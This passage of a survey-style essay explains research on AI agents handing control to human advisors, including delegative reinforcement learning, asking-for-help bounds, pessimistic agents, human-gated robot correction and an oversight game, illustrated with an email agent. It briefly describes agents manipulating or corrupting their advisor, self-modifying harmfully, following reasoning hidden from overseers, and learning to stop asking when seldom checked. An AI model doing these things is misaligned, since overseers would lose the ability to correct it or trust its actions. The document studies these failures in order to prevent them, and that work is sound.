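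The advisor is allowed to make mistakes. The noisily rational person described earlier meets the conditions if her reliability $\beta$ is high enough. Here $\beta$ applies to total value, scaled so that everything the agent could achieve over the whole task is worth 1. On this scale, falling into a trap at the start loses about 1, while wasting one step out of $t$ loses about $1/t$.

Kosoy's three-action example fits the inbox with little change. Each morning, the agent can purge the archive, leave the new post unsorted or sort it. Purging permanently ends all value. Leaving the post earns 0 that day, and sorting it earns 1. Suppose the task lasts 1,000 days and the owner's $\beta$ is 100. She would purge the archive less than once in $10^{43}$ choices. But she would sort the post on only about 52 per cent of days, because a single day's post matters so little on this scale.

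If the agent always handed over, it would get only about half of the available value. Suppose instead that it knows there are three such actions but not which is which. It hands over for a while, sees which action the owner takes most often, and takes that action every day from then on. The agent ends up doing better than the owner because it avoids her lapses.

### Where the two-thirds comes from

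Kosoy proves that the agent obtains nearly all the available value over a long enough horizon if $\beta$ grows faster than $t^{2/3}$, where $t$ is roughly the number of steps that matter. A reader's informal derivation, posted below *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows where the exponent comes from. The reader sets the threshold at $\beta^{-1}t^{-1/x}$ and leaves $x$ open. A larger $x$ raises the threshold, so the agent acts alone more often.

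The agent acts alone on at most about $t$ steps and loses no more than the threshold on each, so the total loss from acting alone is about

$$t \cdot \beta^{-1}t^{-1/x} = \beta^{-1}t^{(x-1)/x}.$$

Handbacks also lose value because the advisor sometimes chooses badly. A noisily rational advisor picks an action that loses $L$ with probability at most $e^{-\beta L}$. The expected loss from that action is at most $Le^{-\beta L}$, which never exceeds $1/(e\beta)$, so the expected loss per handback is about $\beta^{-1}$.

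The number of handbacks depends on how much the agent learns from each one. The agent hands over only when every action has an expected loss above the threshold. Its hypotheses must then differ on which action is best, and the advisor's choice helps the agent distinguish between them. This difference shifts the odds of her choices by about $\beta$ times the threshold, or $t^{-1/x}$. The information in one choice is roughly the square of that shift, $t^{-2/x}$. Because the list of hypotheses is finite, the agent has a limited amount to learn and needs at most about $t^{2/x}$ handbacks, with a total loss of $\beta^{-1}t^{2/x}$.

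Raising $x$ increases the loss from acting alone and reduces the loss from handbacks. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

$$\frac{x-1}{x} = \frac{2}{x}, \quad \text{so } x = 3.$$

The total loss is then about $\beta^{-1}t^{2/3}$, which shrinks to zero only if $\beta$ grows faster than $t^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, the agent hands over about 100 times in 1,000 steps and 10,000 times in 1,000,000, so the share of steps with a handback falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

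The inbox example shows why $\beta$ has to grow faster than $t^{2/3}$. With 1,000 days and a $\beta$ of exactly 100, the owner sorts the post only slightly more often than she leaves it. After 100 handbacks, the agent would pick the wrong one of these two actions about three times in ten. A more reliable owner would make the difference easier to see. All the handbacks in this example come at the start, because the inbox has only one state apart from the trap. In a real inbox, new kinds of threads keep arriving, and the agent would have to hand over again.

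A fallible advisor always has some chance of falling into a trap herself. One reader objected that if this chance were fixed, regret would grow in proportion to $t$. Kosoy replied that the guarantee covers a family of agents and advisors, one pair for each horizon, and that the advisor's chance of falling into a trap approaches zero as the horizon gets longer. The advisor therefore has to become more careful as more depends on her. People do take more care when the stakes are higher, but the theorem assumes that their care keeps increasing without limit.

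The agent can accept a small enough chance of a trap, because total value has an upper limit and even a trap can lose only a finite amount. If it had to be certain that an action was safe, it would have to ask about everything. A designer can also add a penalty for each handback, which Kosoy says requires only a simple adjustment to the proof.

### Corrupted and mistaken advisors

The advisor can stop being a reliable guide if someone sabotages the channel between her and the agent, the agent manipulates her, or somebody else takes her place. Kosoy calls these situations corrupt states. Kosoy assumes that an uncorrupted advisor acts as if corruption would make the agent do her as much harm as it could from then on. She therefore avoids corruption as carefully as she avoids a trap, and the agent learns from her choices to avoid it too. For example, if she never opens links that could let a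 stranger take over her account, the agent learns not to open them either.

The proof requires the agent to be able to avoid corruption for a long time without giving up much value, but not to recognise a corrupted advisor. Kosoy concedes that the assumption about the advisor is generally much too strong. By the time corruption happened, the agent might have learned enough to notice it and carry on alone, so the advisor would not need to fear corruption so much.

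An honest advisor may also be wrong about the world. For example, the owner might think it 95 per cent likely that her email program keeps deleted mail for thirty days. Kosoy handles this by assuming that the agent treats her beliefs as calibrated, meaning that things she thinks 95 per cent likely are true 95 per cent of the time. Over a long horizon, the agent then does about as well as possible, judged by her beliefs. If those beliefs cover only environments an agent could learn without falling into traps, it also does nearly as well as possible in each environment she considers possible.

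The agent can still lose her mail if the program deletes it immediately and there is no sign of this beforehand. Only prior knowledge could help, as in the earlier example of two worlds where the safe action and the trap swap places. Kosoy argues that designers should aim for an agent that makes the best use of its advisor's knowledge, without the designers having to write it all down.

### An advisor who is merely sane

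The advisor in that model has to choose the best action more often than any other. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017) requires only that she never take an action that destroys long-term value and that she have at least some chance of taking a nearly optimal one. For example, an owner who handles her mail almost at random would qualify as long as she never purges the archive.

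In exchange, the agent observes the reward itself, which changes what it learns from a handback. In delegative *inverse* reinforcement learning, the advisor's choices are evidence about her goals, but in delegative reinforcement learning the agent already receives a score for each result and needs her mainly to show which actions are safe. Few email agents receive such a score. An owner could provide one by rating every result, but she would have to do much of the work the agent was supposed to save her.

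The 2019 paper gives a precise algorithm for environments with finitely many states and actions. Each of the agent's $N$ hypotheses describes both an environment and how the advisor behaves in it. At the start of each interval, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, favoring more probable ones, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent checks the hypotheses it has not discarded. The action counts as safe if the advisor might take it in the current state under all of them. Otherwise, the agent hands over.

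Kosoy proves that total regret grows no faster than about $t^{3/4}$ and the number of handbacks no faster than about $t^{1/4}$, where $t = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the horizon and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Ignoring constants, a horizon of 1,000,000 steps gives about 32 handbacks, compared with 10,000 in the inverse version. The agent needs so few because a sane advisor never takes an unsafe action. When she takes an action, the agent can reject every hypothesis under which she would never take it. A noisily rational advisor might have taken it by mistake, so her choice only makes some hypotheses more or less likely.

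The limit on handbacks is large, however, because it contains a factor of $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. This factor is about 32 for ten hypotheses and 1,000 for a hundred, and a realistic description of someone's inbox and habits would need far more than a hundred. The limit also rises as the advisor becomes less likely to act well.

The version with a merely sane advisor can also handle corrupt states, in which both the advice and the reward signal become unreliable. An advisor who is sane in uncorrupted states never leads the agent into a corrupted one. According to *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the same protection covers harmful changes an agent might make to itself.

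### Asking a mentor about risks nobody can see

Kosoy's agents need a list of hypotheses that includes the true one, and they must keep calculating the probability of each. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops both requirements. Its agent can ask a mentor what to do and aims only to avoid catastrophe.

In each of $T$ rounds, the agent sees an input $x_t$, such as an email thread, and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The chance of getting through all the rounds is the product of the payoffs. If the mentor's policy is $\pi^m$, the agent's regret is

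$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

A product sets a much stricter standard than an average. An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe in each round has an excellent average but only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 rounds safely. Plaut and colleagues therefore require both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question to approach zero as $T$ grows.

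The agent never observes the payoffs. In practice, people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, and it can apply them to other inputs under an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. The assumption is that if the mentor's action was right for one input, using it for a similar one adds a risk of at most $L$ times the distance between the two, where $L$ is a constant. If the owner keeps a thread about a deposit of £900, keeping a similar thread about £910 should be almost as safe as what she would do with it herself.

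This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor a question approaches zero, the worst-case regret of any algorithm approaches 1. In the worst case, the agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

Their proof divides the inputs into many small sections. One of two actions is right in each section, and the agent can't use the answer in one section to work out the answer in another. A single wrong action adds only a tiny risk, but the agent has to guess in every section where it has never asked. Suppose $L$ is 1 and there are 1,000,000 rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. Each mistake adds a risk of at most 0.005 per cent. But the agent knows the answer in at most a tenth of the sections, and its chance of getting through all the rounds is about 1 in 77,000.

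The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues give two conditions, either of which is enough. The first is a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes a good learner makes if it sees the right answer after every round, even when an adversary picks the inputs. The second is a finite VC dimension, together with inputs that are not too concentrated. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which every possible combination of answers matches some policy in the class.

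Suppose the owner keeps a thread whenever the sum involved is above some limit, and the agent knows the rule has this form but doesn't know the limit. The class of such rules has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule keeps a thread about £100 and deletes one about £200. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary could keep sending threads about sums ever closer to the limit. If the sums are spread out enough, the agent can learn the rule with few questions.

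The algorithm has two parts. The first gives a weight to each policy the mentor might have, asks the mentor for help at random moments, and lowers the weights of policies that predicted the wrong answer. This limits how many mistakes the agent makes. The second asks for help unless the mentor, when asked about a similar input before, took the action the agent now proposes. This limits how bad each mistake can be. The agent needs both parts because a rare mistake in an unfamiliar case could be fatal, and many small risks add up.

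### When actions have lasting effects

The 2024 model scores the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, and only on safety. An email agent could get a perfect score by never deleting anything. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to an agent that also has to earn reward and whose actions determine which situations it meets later.

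Regret is now the difference in expected total reward between the mentor and the agent when each starts from the same state and acts alone for $T$ steps. If the agent purges the archive on the first day and the mentor would not have, regret includes the reward lost on every later day when the archive would have been useful. The agent has no resets and never observes its reward, and the number of possible states may be infinite.

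The proof builds the algorithm in stages. It starts with a standard learner that sees the right answer after every round, and shows that the learner still works if it asks for the answer only at random moments. Adding the rule about unfamiliar situations turns the learner into an agent that avoids catastrophe. The last stage leaves the algorithm unchanged and shows that if an algorithm's total added risk of irreversible harm is at most $R$ in every problem that meets the assumptions, its reward falls short of the mentor's by at most $(T+1)R$.

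To prove this, Plaut and colleagues split regret into two parts: how much worse the agent acts than the mentor would in the situations it reaches, and how much worse those situations are than the ones the mentor would reach. They treat a step towards worse situations as a kind of catastrophe, so the bound on catastrophes also limits the second part. If $R$ approaches zero as $T$ grows, the average shortfall per step approaches zero too.

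The regret and the number of questions grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With one dimension and 1,000,000 steps, the agent asks about 32,000 questions, ignoring constants. With ten dimensions it asks about 530,000, more than one for every two steps. An email thread has far more than ten relevant features, so this agent would save its owner little work for a very long time. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of earlier examples so it does not have to learn everything by asking.

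The agent must also measure perfectly how much a new situation differs from familiar ones. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is still an unsolved problem, and failing to detect one where a mistake cannot be undone removes the protection. For example, two threads may look alike to a program when only one contains a signed contract.

Plaut and colleagues contrast their result with Kosoy's, which covers only finitely many states and hypotheses. They also say that Kosoy's regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states, but Kosoy's 2019 theorem gives the bound in terms of the number of hypotheses. Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward even if its advisor rarely acts optimally, whereas the agent of Plaut and colleagues is only guaranteed to approach its mentor's performance.

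### A pessimistic agent

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) start with a cautious agent and add a mentor so that caution doesn't stop the agent from acting. The agent assigns a probability to each of its models of the world. If it is 95 per cent pessimistic, it takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to more than 95 per cent. For each policy, it finds the model in that set under which the policy does worst, and it chooses the policy with the best worst case.

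To decide whether to hand over, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and estimates how well the mentor would do in that world. The mentor acts if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. The mentor also acts if the agent's worst-case value is zero, which means the agent sees no policy it can rely on.

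Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of a handback approaches zero. Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. This holds even if its designers never thought of the event or cannot define it, as long as the agent's models are rich enough to detect it.

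The proof relies on a model that matches the real world exactly until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Past experience cannot count against this model, because the event has never happened. A pessimistic enough agent therefore keeps the model in the set it considers, and so assigns causing the event a worst-case value of zero. If the email agent has never seen anyone purge the archive, it cannot rule out that a purge would lead to zero reward forever, so it does something else or hands over.

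The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. The chance that it causes the event first is at most the share of belief it ignores divided by the initial probability of the model in which the event ruins everything. If that probability is one in a million, the agent must be 99.999999 per cent pessimistic to keep the chance at or below 1 per cent. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period with the mentor in control would help by raising the probability of the true model and of the matching models.

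The same argument applies to good events, so an agent this pessimistic will not be the first to try a useful new way of filing. The person has to set every precedent. The agent can still improve on her behavior by choosing her better actions more often than she does. In one example, a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two options, although one gives twice the reward of the other. The agent ends up choosing the better option more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

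Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long any of this takes, and exact calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models. Kosoy does give rates, as do Plaut and colleagues, but only by assuming a finite list of hypotheses or a class of policies simple enough to learn.

### Whether the advisor can do her part

The most serious objection to this view is that it assumes the hardest part, an advisor who never causes a catastrophe. She must be able to tell which actions are catastrophic, and that may require her to understand much of what the agent knows about the world. Kosoy accepts that the assumption is strong, and *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* describes it as still unrealistic for real people. The regret bound of Plaut and colleagues is of little value if the mentor is likely to cause a disaster. They suggest that if no one can do a task safely,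 it may be better not to give it to an agent.

Part of Kosoy's answer is that someone has to know about traps beforehand. Kosoy argues that people have this knowledge for tasks they already do, and that the remaining problem is to get it into the algorithm. Much of this knowledge is intuitive and hard to write down, which is a reason to let a person act when the agent is unsure. This is a good answer for email, since people manage their inboxes without destroying them, but it is weaker for tasks nobody has done before.

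The objection is also stronger when the person takes control partway through the agent's plan. Kosoy thinks it may be reasonable to assume that an advisor acts sanely when she works alone, but not when she works with an agent. Even an agent that behaved exactly as she would have might be following reasoning she cannot see, so she could not continue it. For example, the owner might find half her threads in a new folder and delete it, not knowing that the agent was gathering evidence for her lawyer.

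As a remedy, Kosoy proposes that the advisor keep a diary of her reasoning as she works. The agent treats the diary as part of the environment. Because the agent does only what she might do, it also keeps the diary up to date, and she can read it when she takes control. A critic gave the example of an agent building a nuclear reactor for an advisor who doesn't understand reactors. Kosoy replied that she would not build one without first reading an explanation, so the agent would not either. The critic thought this amounted to requiring transparency. Kosoy agreed that one could call it that, but argued that it would follow from the model without a separate technique. Kosoy had not yet analysed the idea formally, and it works only if the explanation is true and the advisor can follow it.

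Some catastrophes will happen unless somebody prevents them, and an advisor may not be able to do so alone. The standard model excludes these cases because it assumes that the advisor can avoid every catastrophe. MIRI reports that Kosoy has developed a variant in which the agent can deal with catastrophes that its advisor could not. In this variant, following the advisor may carry a small probability of permanent loss.

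An advisor can sometimes avoid carrying out a catastrophic plan even if she would not recognise it as one. Cohen and Hutter observe that some disasters require a long, complicated sequence of actions that a person would never take by accident. She could safely act in the agent's place, and the agent could learn from what she does. But if she had to watch the agent and stop it in time, she might find nothing wrong with any of the steps.

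## The view that the person watching should choose when to take over

Many failures are obvious to anyone watching, although a supervisor may not notice a disaster that builds up through innocent-looking steps. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe a robot arm that had to pick up a ring and move it. Its gripper closed without catching the ring. An automatic recovery system steered the arm back to the path of an earlier successful run, and the arm completed the delivery motion without the ring. A person would have seen the empty gripper straight away. The basic argument for human gating is that a person who sees a problem should be able to take over, whether or not the agent has detected it.

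### What the agent's alarm can miss

An agent that is confidently wrong doesn't hand over control. The email agent might be almost certain that a message headed "Final reminder" is spam and start to delete it. If its owner is watching, she can recognise her accountant's name and take over.

A separate alarm helps only if it can detect the policy's mistakes, and the two often learn from the same data. Many current robot policies also plan a short run of movements (an action chunk) at a time. Tang and Zhi (2026) point out in *AutoIntervene* that such a policy can keep moving smoothly after it has stopped making progress. In one test, they lowered an object so that the robot's usual grasp failed, though the object looked much the same to the cameras. One version of their alarm, which did not track progress through the task, called for help in only 30 per cent of these cases. Without a call for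 help, the robot could keep repeating the failed grasp.

### From copying to correcting

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a robot only on a person's demonstrations. The person does the task well, so the demonstrations rarely include the situations that follow an error. A small error can therefore take the robot somewhere unfamiliar, where it is more likely to make another error, which takes it further from the demonstrations.

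Suppose the robot has a 0.1 per cent chance of making its first error at each step, and that it gets every step after that error wrong. It then takes about 5 wrong steps on average in a task of 100 steps and about 19 in a task of 200, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of wrong steps. A robot that recovered at once from each error would average 0.1 wrong steps in the shorter task and 0.2 in the longer one.

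In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The robot acts, and the person labels each situation it reaches with the action she would have taken. The robot then retrains on all the data collected so far, including the situations its own mistakes led to, and the cycle repeats.

*LazyDAgger* notes that labelling every situation, as DAgger requires, takes a person a great deal of time, and that people find it hard to judge the right action in a strange situation if they cannot act in it themselves. For example, a driver might well steer out of a real skid but would struggle to give the correct steering angle for each photograph in a series showing one.

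Michael Kelly and colleagues addressed this in 2019 with HG-DAgger, or human-gated DAgger. The person watches the robot, takes control when she sees trouble, and keeps it until the robot is back in a good situation. The robot learns from everything she did while in control. She can see the effect of each action before choosing the next, and the robot gets an example of a whole recovery.

### One round of training

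Tang and Zhi trained a two-armed robot in this human-gated way on seven tasks, including folding a towel, taking apart a pegged object and packing a box with a lid. A round went as follows:

1. The robot started with a policy trained on 30 demonstrations of the task.
2. The robot worked while an operator watched. The operator had a pair of "leader" arms, which the robot's own arms could follow. While the policy was in control, it moved the leader arms too, so they were already in position for a takeover.
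3. When the operator took over, the robot's arms followed the leader arms until the operator returned control.
4. The system saved each stretch of human control as a separate recording. Tang and Zhi kept the recordings from five successful runs per task.
5. The robot retrained by imitation, drawing two thirds of its examples from the old data and one third from the new. It then went back to work with the updated policy.

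Because the recordings are separate, no training example begins with the robot's actions and ends with the person's. The old data stay in the training set so that the robot keeps training on what it could already do.

Average success across the seven tasks rose from 30.9 per cent to 45.7 per cent after one round of corrections and 68.6 per cent after two. Tang and Zhi measured this over 25 runs per task without human help. Over the two rounds, the operator spent an average of 180 seconds per task in control. Tang and Zhi also trained another policy on ten extra full demonstrations, which took about 466 seconds per task and raised success to only 56.0 per cent. Corrections therefore taught the robot more in less than half the time, although the 180 seconds do not include the time the operator spent watching.

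### The jump when a person takes over

A takeover can itself cause an accident. Suppose a robot hand is holding a drill, and the operator wears a glove that makes the robot copy the position of her hand. If her hand is open when she takes over, the robot's hand opens too and drops the drill. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a gesture jump.

Their remedy is to copy the change in her hand position since the takeover. If $t_0$ is the moment of takeover, and $v_i$ is the line from the wrist to the tip of finger $i$, the robot tries to satisfy

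$$v_i^{\text{robot}}(t) - v_i^{\text{robot}}(t_0) \approx v_i^{\text{human}}(t) - v_i^{\text{human}}(t_0).$$

At $t_0$ both sides are zero, so the robot's hand stays where it is until she moves hers. Other terms in the calculation help the robot's hand pinch accurately, keep its fingers from colliding and smooth its movements.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a drill and a bread clip, with three takeovers in each of ten trials. Direct copying often made the robot drop the object or let go of the drill's trigger. The new method kept the grasp stable in nearly every trial and reduced the average jump by 99.8 per cent for the clip and about 99 per cent for the drill.

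The operators also generally worked well after taking over. In ten trials of picking up and placing small parts, they failed one grasp, compared with eight under direct copying, and finished in 42.8 seconds on average instead of 52.9. But they pressed the drill's trigger in only eight of ten trials, compared with all ten under direct copying. Li and colleagues attribute this to a slight difference in how the fingers respond, which takes some getting used to.

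In what Li and colleagues call copilot mode, the policy keeps control and the person adds small corrections to its movements instead of taking over fully. They trained policies on an extra hour of different kinds of data and scored each one on how much of three long tasks it completed. Policies trained on corrections scored 19 per cent higher on average than those trained on ordinary demonstrations, and copilot corrections generally worked better than full takeovers. Li and colleagues suggest that copilot data stay closer to what the robot does on its own. If so, a person who keeps control for a long time may teach the robot about situations it would not reach. The evidence is limited because each policy had only ten test runs.

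### The cost of watching

The main objection to human gating is that somebody has to watch all the time. *LazyDAgger* adds that this person has to know when to give control back, which means guessing what the robot will do next.

An earlier agent-gated method, SafeDAgger, trained a classifier to predict whether the robot's action would differ from the person's by more than a set amount. The robot handed over control when the classifier predicted a large difference and took it back when the classifier predicted a small one. Prediction errors often ended the person's turn too soon, so control switched back and forth.

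LazyDAgger keeps this test for handing control to the person, but it decides when to return control to the robot by comparing the robot's proposed actions with the person's actual ones and applying a lower threshold. During training, it adds small random disturbances to the person's actions so that they demonstrate how to recover from a wider range of situations.

In a test on a real robot, a human supervisor helped with a crumpled cloth that the robot had to smooth, align and fold into a triangle. Each method had ten attempts:

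| Method | Successes | Switches of control | Actions by the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, no help | 0 | none | none |
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 |

LazyDAgger needed nine more actions from the person but 32 fewer switches, so it burdens her less if a switch takes more than 9/32 (about 0.28) of the time an action takes. It reduced switching by 46 to 79 per cent in three simulated tasks, but the supervisor in those tasks was another program. Both of its failures with the cloth happened because the robot kept control when its planned action was far from the person's. A person watching might have prevented these failures, but a better rule for returning control could not have.

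ThriftyDAgger, also from 2021, tests for risk as well as novelty, because a familiar situation can still be dangerous. A robot may have seen a peg near the edge of a hole many times and still be likely to drop it. Hoque and colleagues trained a second model to estimate the chance that the robot would complete the task from its current position, and defined risk as one minus this estimate. The supervisor sets a budget for interventions, and the algorithm adjusts its thresholds to fit.

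In the ThriftyDAgger user study, ten people each supervised three robots while doing a separate concentration task. Compared with the next best algorithm, ThriftyDAgger improved the robots' performance by 80 per cent and the people's performance on their own task by 58 per cent. This supports the idea that letting the agent decide when to hand over control frees people to do other work, though ten participants is a small sample.

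### Automatic switching in 2026

The newer systems have better alarms. AutoIntervene stores the moments in its training data, each with the camera images and the 40 actions that followed. When the policy proposes its next movements, the system looks up moments that resemble the present one. It scores how closely the scene matches and how far the proposed movements are from what happened then. If either score is poor on two checks in a row, the system passes control to the operator.

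While the policy is in control, the system compares the current scene only with moments near the same stage of the task, because a similar scene at another stage may call for a different action. Once the operator takes over, the system searches all the moments, since she may have moved the task forward.

Tang and Zhi set the thresholds by running the same comparison on six successful demonstrations kept out of training. The policy gives up control when a score falls among the worst 5 per cent of these results, and regains it only when that score is outside the worst 30 per cent. The test for regaining control is therefore stricter than the test for keeping it, as in LazyDAgger, but the designers do not have to choose each cut-off score by hand.

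Tang and Zhi tested the switching by moving a box 5 cm so that the robot's grasp would fail. AutoIntervene passed control to the operator after every failure, returned it correctly each time and raised no false alarms in ten normal runs. A version of LazyDAgger they had adapted to the same robot caught 40 per cent of the failures and raised a false alarm in eight of the ten normal runs. The test covered only one kind of disturbance on one task, so it does not show how well AutoIntervene would detect other failures.

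Tang and Zhi also compared automatic with manual switching on the seven training tasks. After two rounds, average success was 80.0 per cent with automatic switching and 68.6 per cent with manual switching. The operator was in control for an average of 123 seconds per task with automatic switching and 180 seconds with manual switching. Manual switching did slightly better on two of the tasks, by one run out of 25 on each.

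This is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of gating here, and it favours the agent. However, Tang and Zhi's explanation concerns when the agent resumes control. An operator who switches manually may keep control after the robot has recovered, which adds examples of things it can already do and dilutes the useful ones. This supports letting the agent decide when to take control back, but it doesn't show that the agent is better at deciding when to give control up. Tang and Zhi did not test letting the person choose when to take over and the agent choose when to resume, which would combine the advantages of both.

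Lin and colleagues go further and hand most corrections to other programs. In UniIntervene++, a learned intervention agent decides what controls the robot. It can choose the policy that is still learning, a controller that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, or a routine of programmed movements, such as reopening the gripper and trying again. It learns the value of each choice from the results, with a penalty for using help. It also periodically runs the policy without help, because successes achieved with help could hide how much the policy has improved. A person can still step in for safety.

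They tested it on moving a ring, inserting a tube, inserting a USB plug, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. The average success rate was 89.67 per cent, against 83.67 per cent for HIL-SERL, a system that relies on an operator for corrections. People controlled the robot for 0.77 per cent of training steps, compared with 54.03 per cent under HIL-SERL. On the ring task, the learning policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent during training, and its success rate rose from zero to 88 per cent.

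The robot still received some form of intervention during 56.04 per cent of training steps, nearly all of it automated. When Lin and colleagues removed the programmed routine, success fell to zero on both tasks where they tried this. Much of the human effort had therefore gone into preparing the helpers beforehand. The 0.77 per cent also leaves out any time people spent watching in case they had to step in. And because designers have already specified the helpers' goal, the helpers' corrections give the robot no new evidence about what a person wants. Similarly, an email agent corrected by another program would learn nothing more about its owner.

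### Showing the person what comes next

Making the robot easier to supervise can also improve human gating. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the operator a headset that draws the gripper's planned path in the real workspace. This preview shows the next 30 movements, or a second and a half, and updates twice a second. If the robot is meant to put a carrot in a pot and the path leads towards the pot before the robot has picked up the carrot, the operator can take over before the mistake happens. The preview continues during the takeover, so she can also see when it would be safe to hand back control.

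The system uses her decision to hold on as information. If she keeps control after seeing a planned path, it treats that path as rejected and pairs it with the movements that the robot then made. The last path she saw before letting go counts as accepted. For each pair, the training method compares how badly the policy fits the rejected movements $A^-$ and the corrected ones $A^+$:

$$\Delta = \ell(A^-) - \ell(A^+).$$

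Here $\ell$ is the policy's usual training error, so a positive $\Delta$ means the policy fits the correction better. Training increases $\Delta$ while the policy continues to train on the original demonstrations.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on picking up a banana, folding a towel, cooking a carrot and putting a lemon in a drawer. They fixed human effort at five correction episodes per condition. With one type of policy, average success was 70.3 per cent, compared with 44.0 for HG-DAgger. With a larger pretrained policy, tested on every task except the banana, it was 76.9 per cent, compared with 57.8.

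The preview was not enough to produce this gain. In a further test with the smallest sets of demonstrations, Jiang and colleagues varied how they collected the corrections and how the robot learned from them. These are the average success rates over the four tasks:

| How the robot learned | Corrections without the preview | Corrections with the preview | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the corrections (HG-DAgger) | 37% | 40% | 52% |
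| Preferring corrections to rejected paths | 31% | 54% | 12% |

The preview made little difference under plain imitation but helped a great deal when the robot also learned from the rejected paths. However, plain imitation of mixed data did almost as well as the full method, and the full method nearly failed when trained on the same mixture. Anyone using the full method would have to collect all the corrections in the same way.

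The preview had a clearer effect on how the robot behaved. A person who corrects a mistake after it happens has to demonstrate a recovery, and the robot may then perform recoveries when nothing has gone wrong. Robots trained on early corrections performed these unnecessary recoveries about a tenth as often. An email agent could offer a similar preview by listing the next ten messages it plans to delete, though its owner would still have to read the list.

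### When both sides choose

In *The Oversight Game*, a fixed policy proposes an action at each step. The agent chooses whether to act on it or ask, and at the same time the person chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. If the agent asks and the person oversees, she can replace the action or shut the system down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

The game's guarantees require it to be a potential game. This means that a single function $\Phi$ tracks both players' incentives: if one player changes policy and the other does not, that player's expected total reward changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$. The values to the agent and the person can then be written as

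$$V^{A} = \Phi(\pi_A, \pi_H) + U^{A}(\pi_H), \qquad V^{H} = \Phi(\pi_A, \pi_H) + U^{H}(\pi_A),$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_H$ are their policies. Each player's extra term $U$ depends only on what the other one does.

The first theorem is that if the agent does at least as well by acting as by asking in some state, its choice to act cannot make the person worse off. This also assumes that $U^H$ does not fall when the agent stops asking, meaning that she gets no benefit from the questions themselves apart from the effects $\Phi$ already covers. Her policy has not changed, so $U^A$ has not changed, and any gain to the agent must come from $\Phi$. Her value changes by that gain plus the change in $U^H$, and neither is negative.

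The second theorem requires both players to have the same reward, which makes the game a potential game. Both players lose a large amount for an unsafe action and a small amount whenever the agent asks or the person oversees. If any pair of policies avoids every unsafe action, some pair does so with the least possible oversight. Neither player can reduce that oversight alone without allowing an unsafe action.

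However, this does not guarantee that the players will learn the safe pair. Take the values from the paper's first experiment, where an unsafe action costs 50 and asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each. If the proposed action is certain to be unsafe, and oversight would prevent it, the rewards for that step are:

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent acts** | −50 | −50.1 |
| **Agent asks** | −50.1 | −0.2 |

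The best result is for the agent to ask and the person to oversee. But if the agent always acts and the person always trusts it, neither can gain by changing alone, so they can get stuck there. This is more likely when the risk is small. If the action has a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe, the agent gains from asking only if the person oversees more than 20 per cent of the time. An email agent whose owner seldom checks its questions would learn to stop asking.

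The players learned to cooperate in the experiments. The first experiment used a grid where the fixed policy had learned an efficient route before the researchers put lava across it. The overseer knew only which moves would avoid the lava and picked one of them at random. Unsafe moves fell from about 15 per cent to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and both players ended up intervening at about 28 per cent of steps.

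The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant had to use software tools on unclear instructions, such as a request to place a first trade that gave no amount. Two language models with about 30 billion parameters played the agent and the person. After training, the agent asked at 99.4 per cent of risky steps and 3.9 per cent of safe ones, and the simulated person oversaw 99.8 per cent of risky steps and 2.7 per cent of safe ones. Real people may be much less consistent. The models also learned by trial and error, with penalties for unsafe actions, so this kind of training should take place in simulation rather than on real users' accounts.

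The game also gives the person less power than human gating does, because she cannot stop an agent that chooses to act. The restriction is deliberate and lets the paper study what would lead an agent to ask when forcing it to stop is impractical or impossible. Yue was in much the same position with her email agent.

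## The view that interruption should not depend on the agent's beliefs about goals

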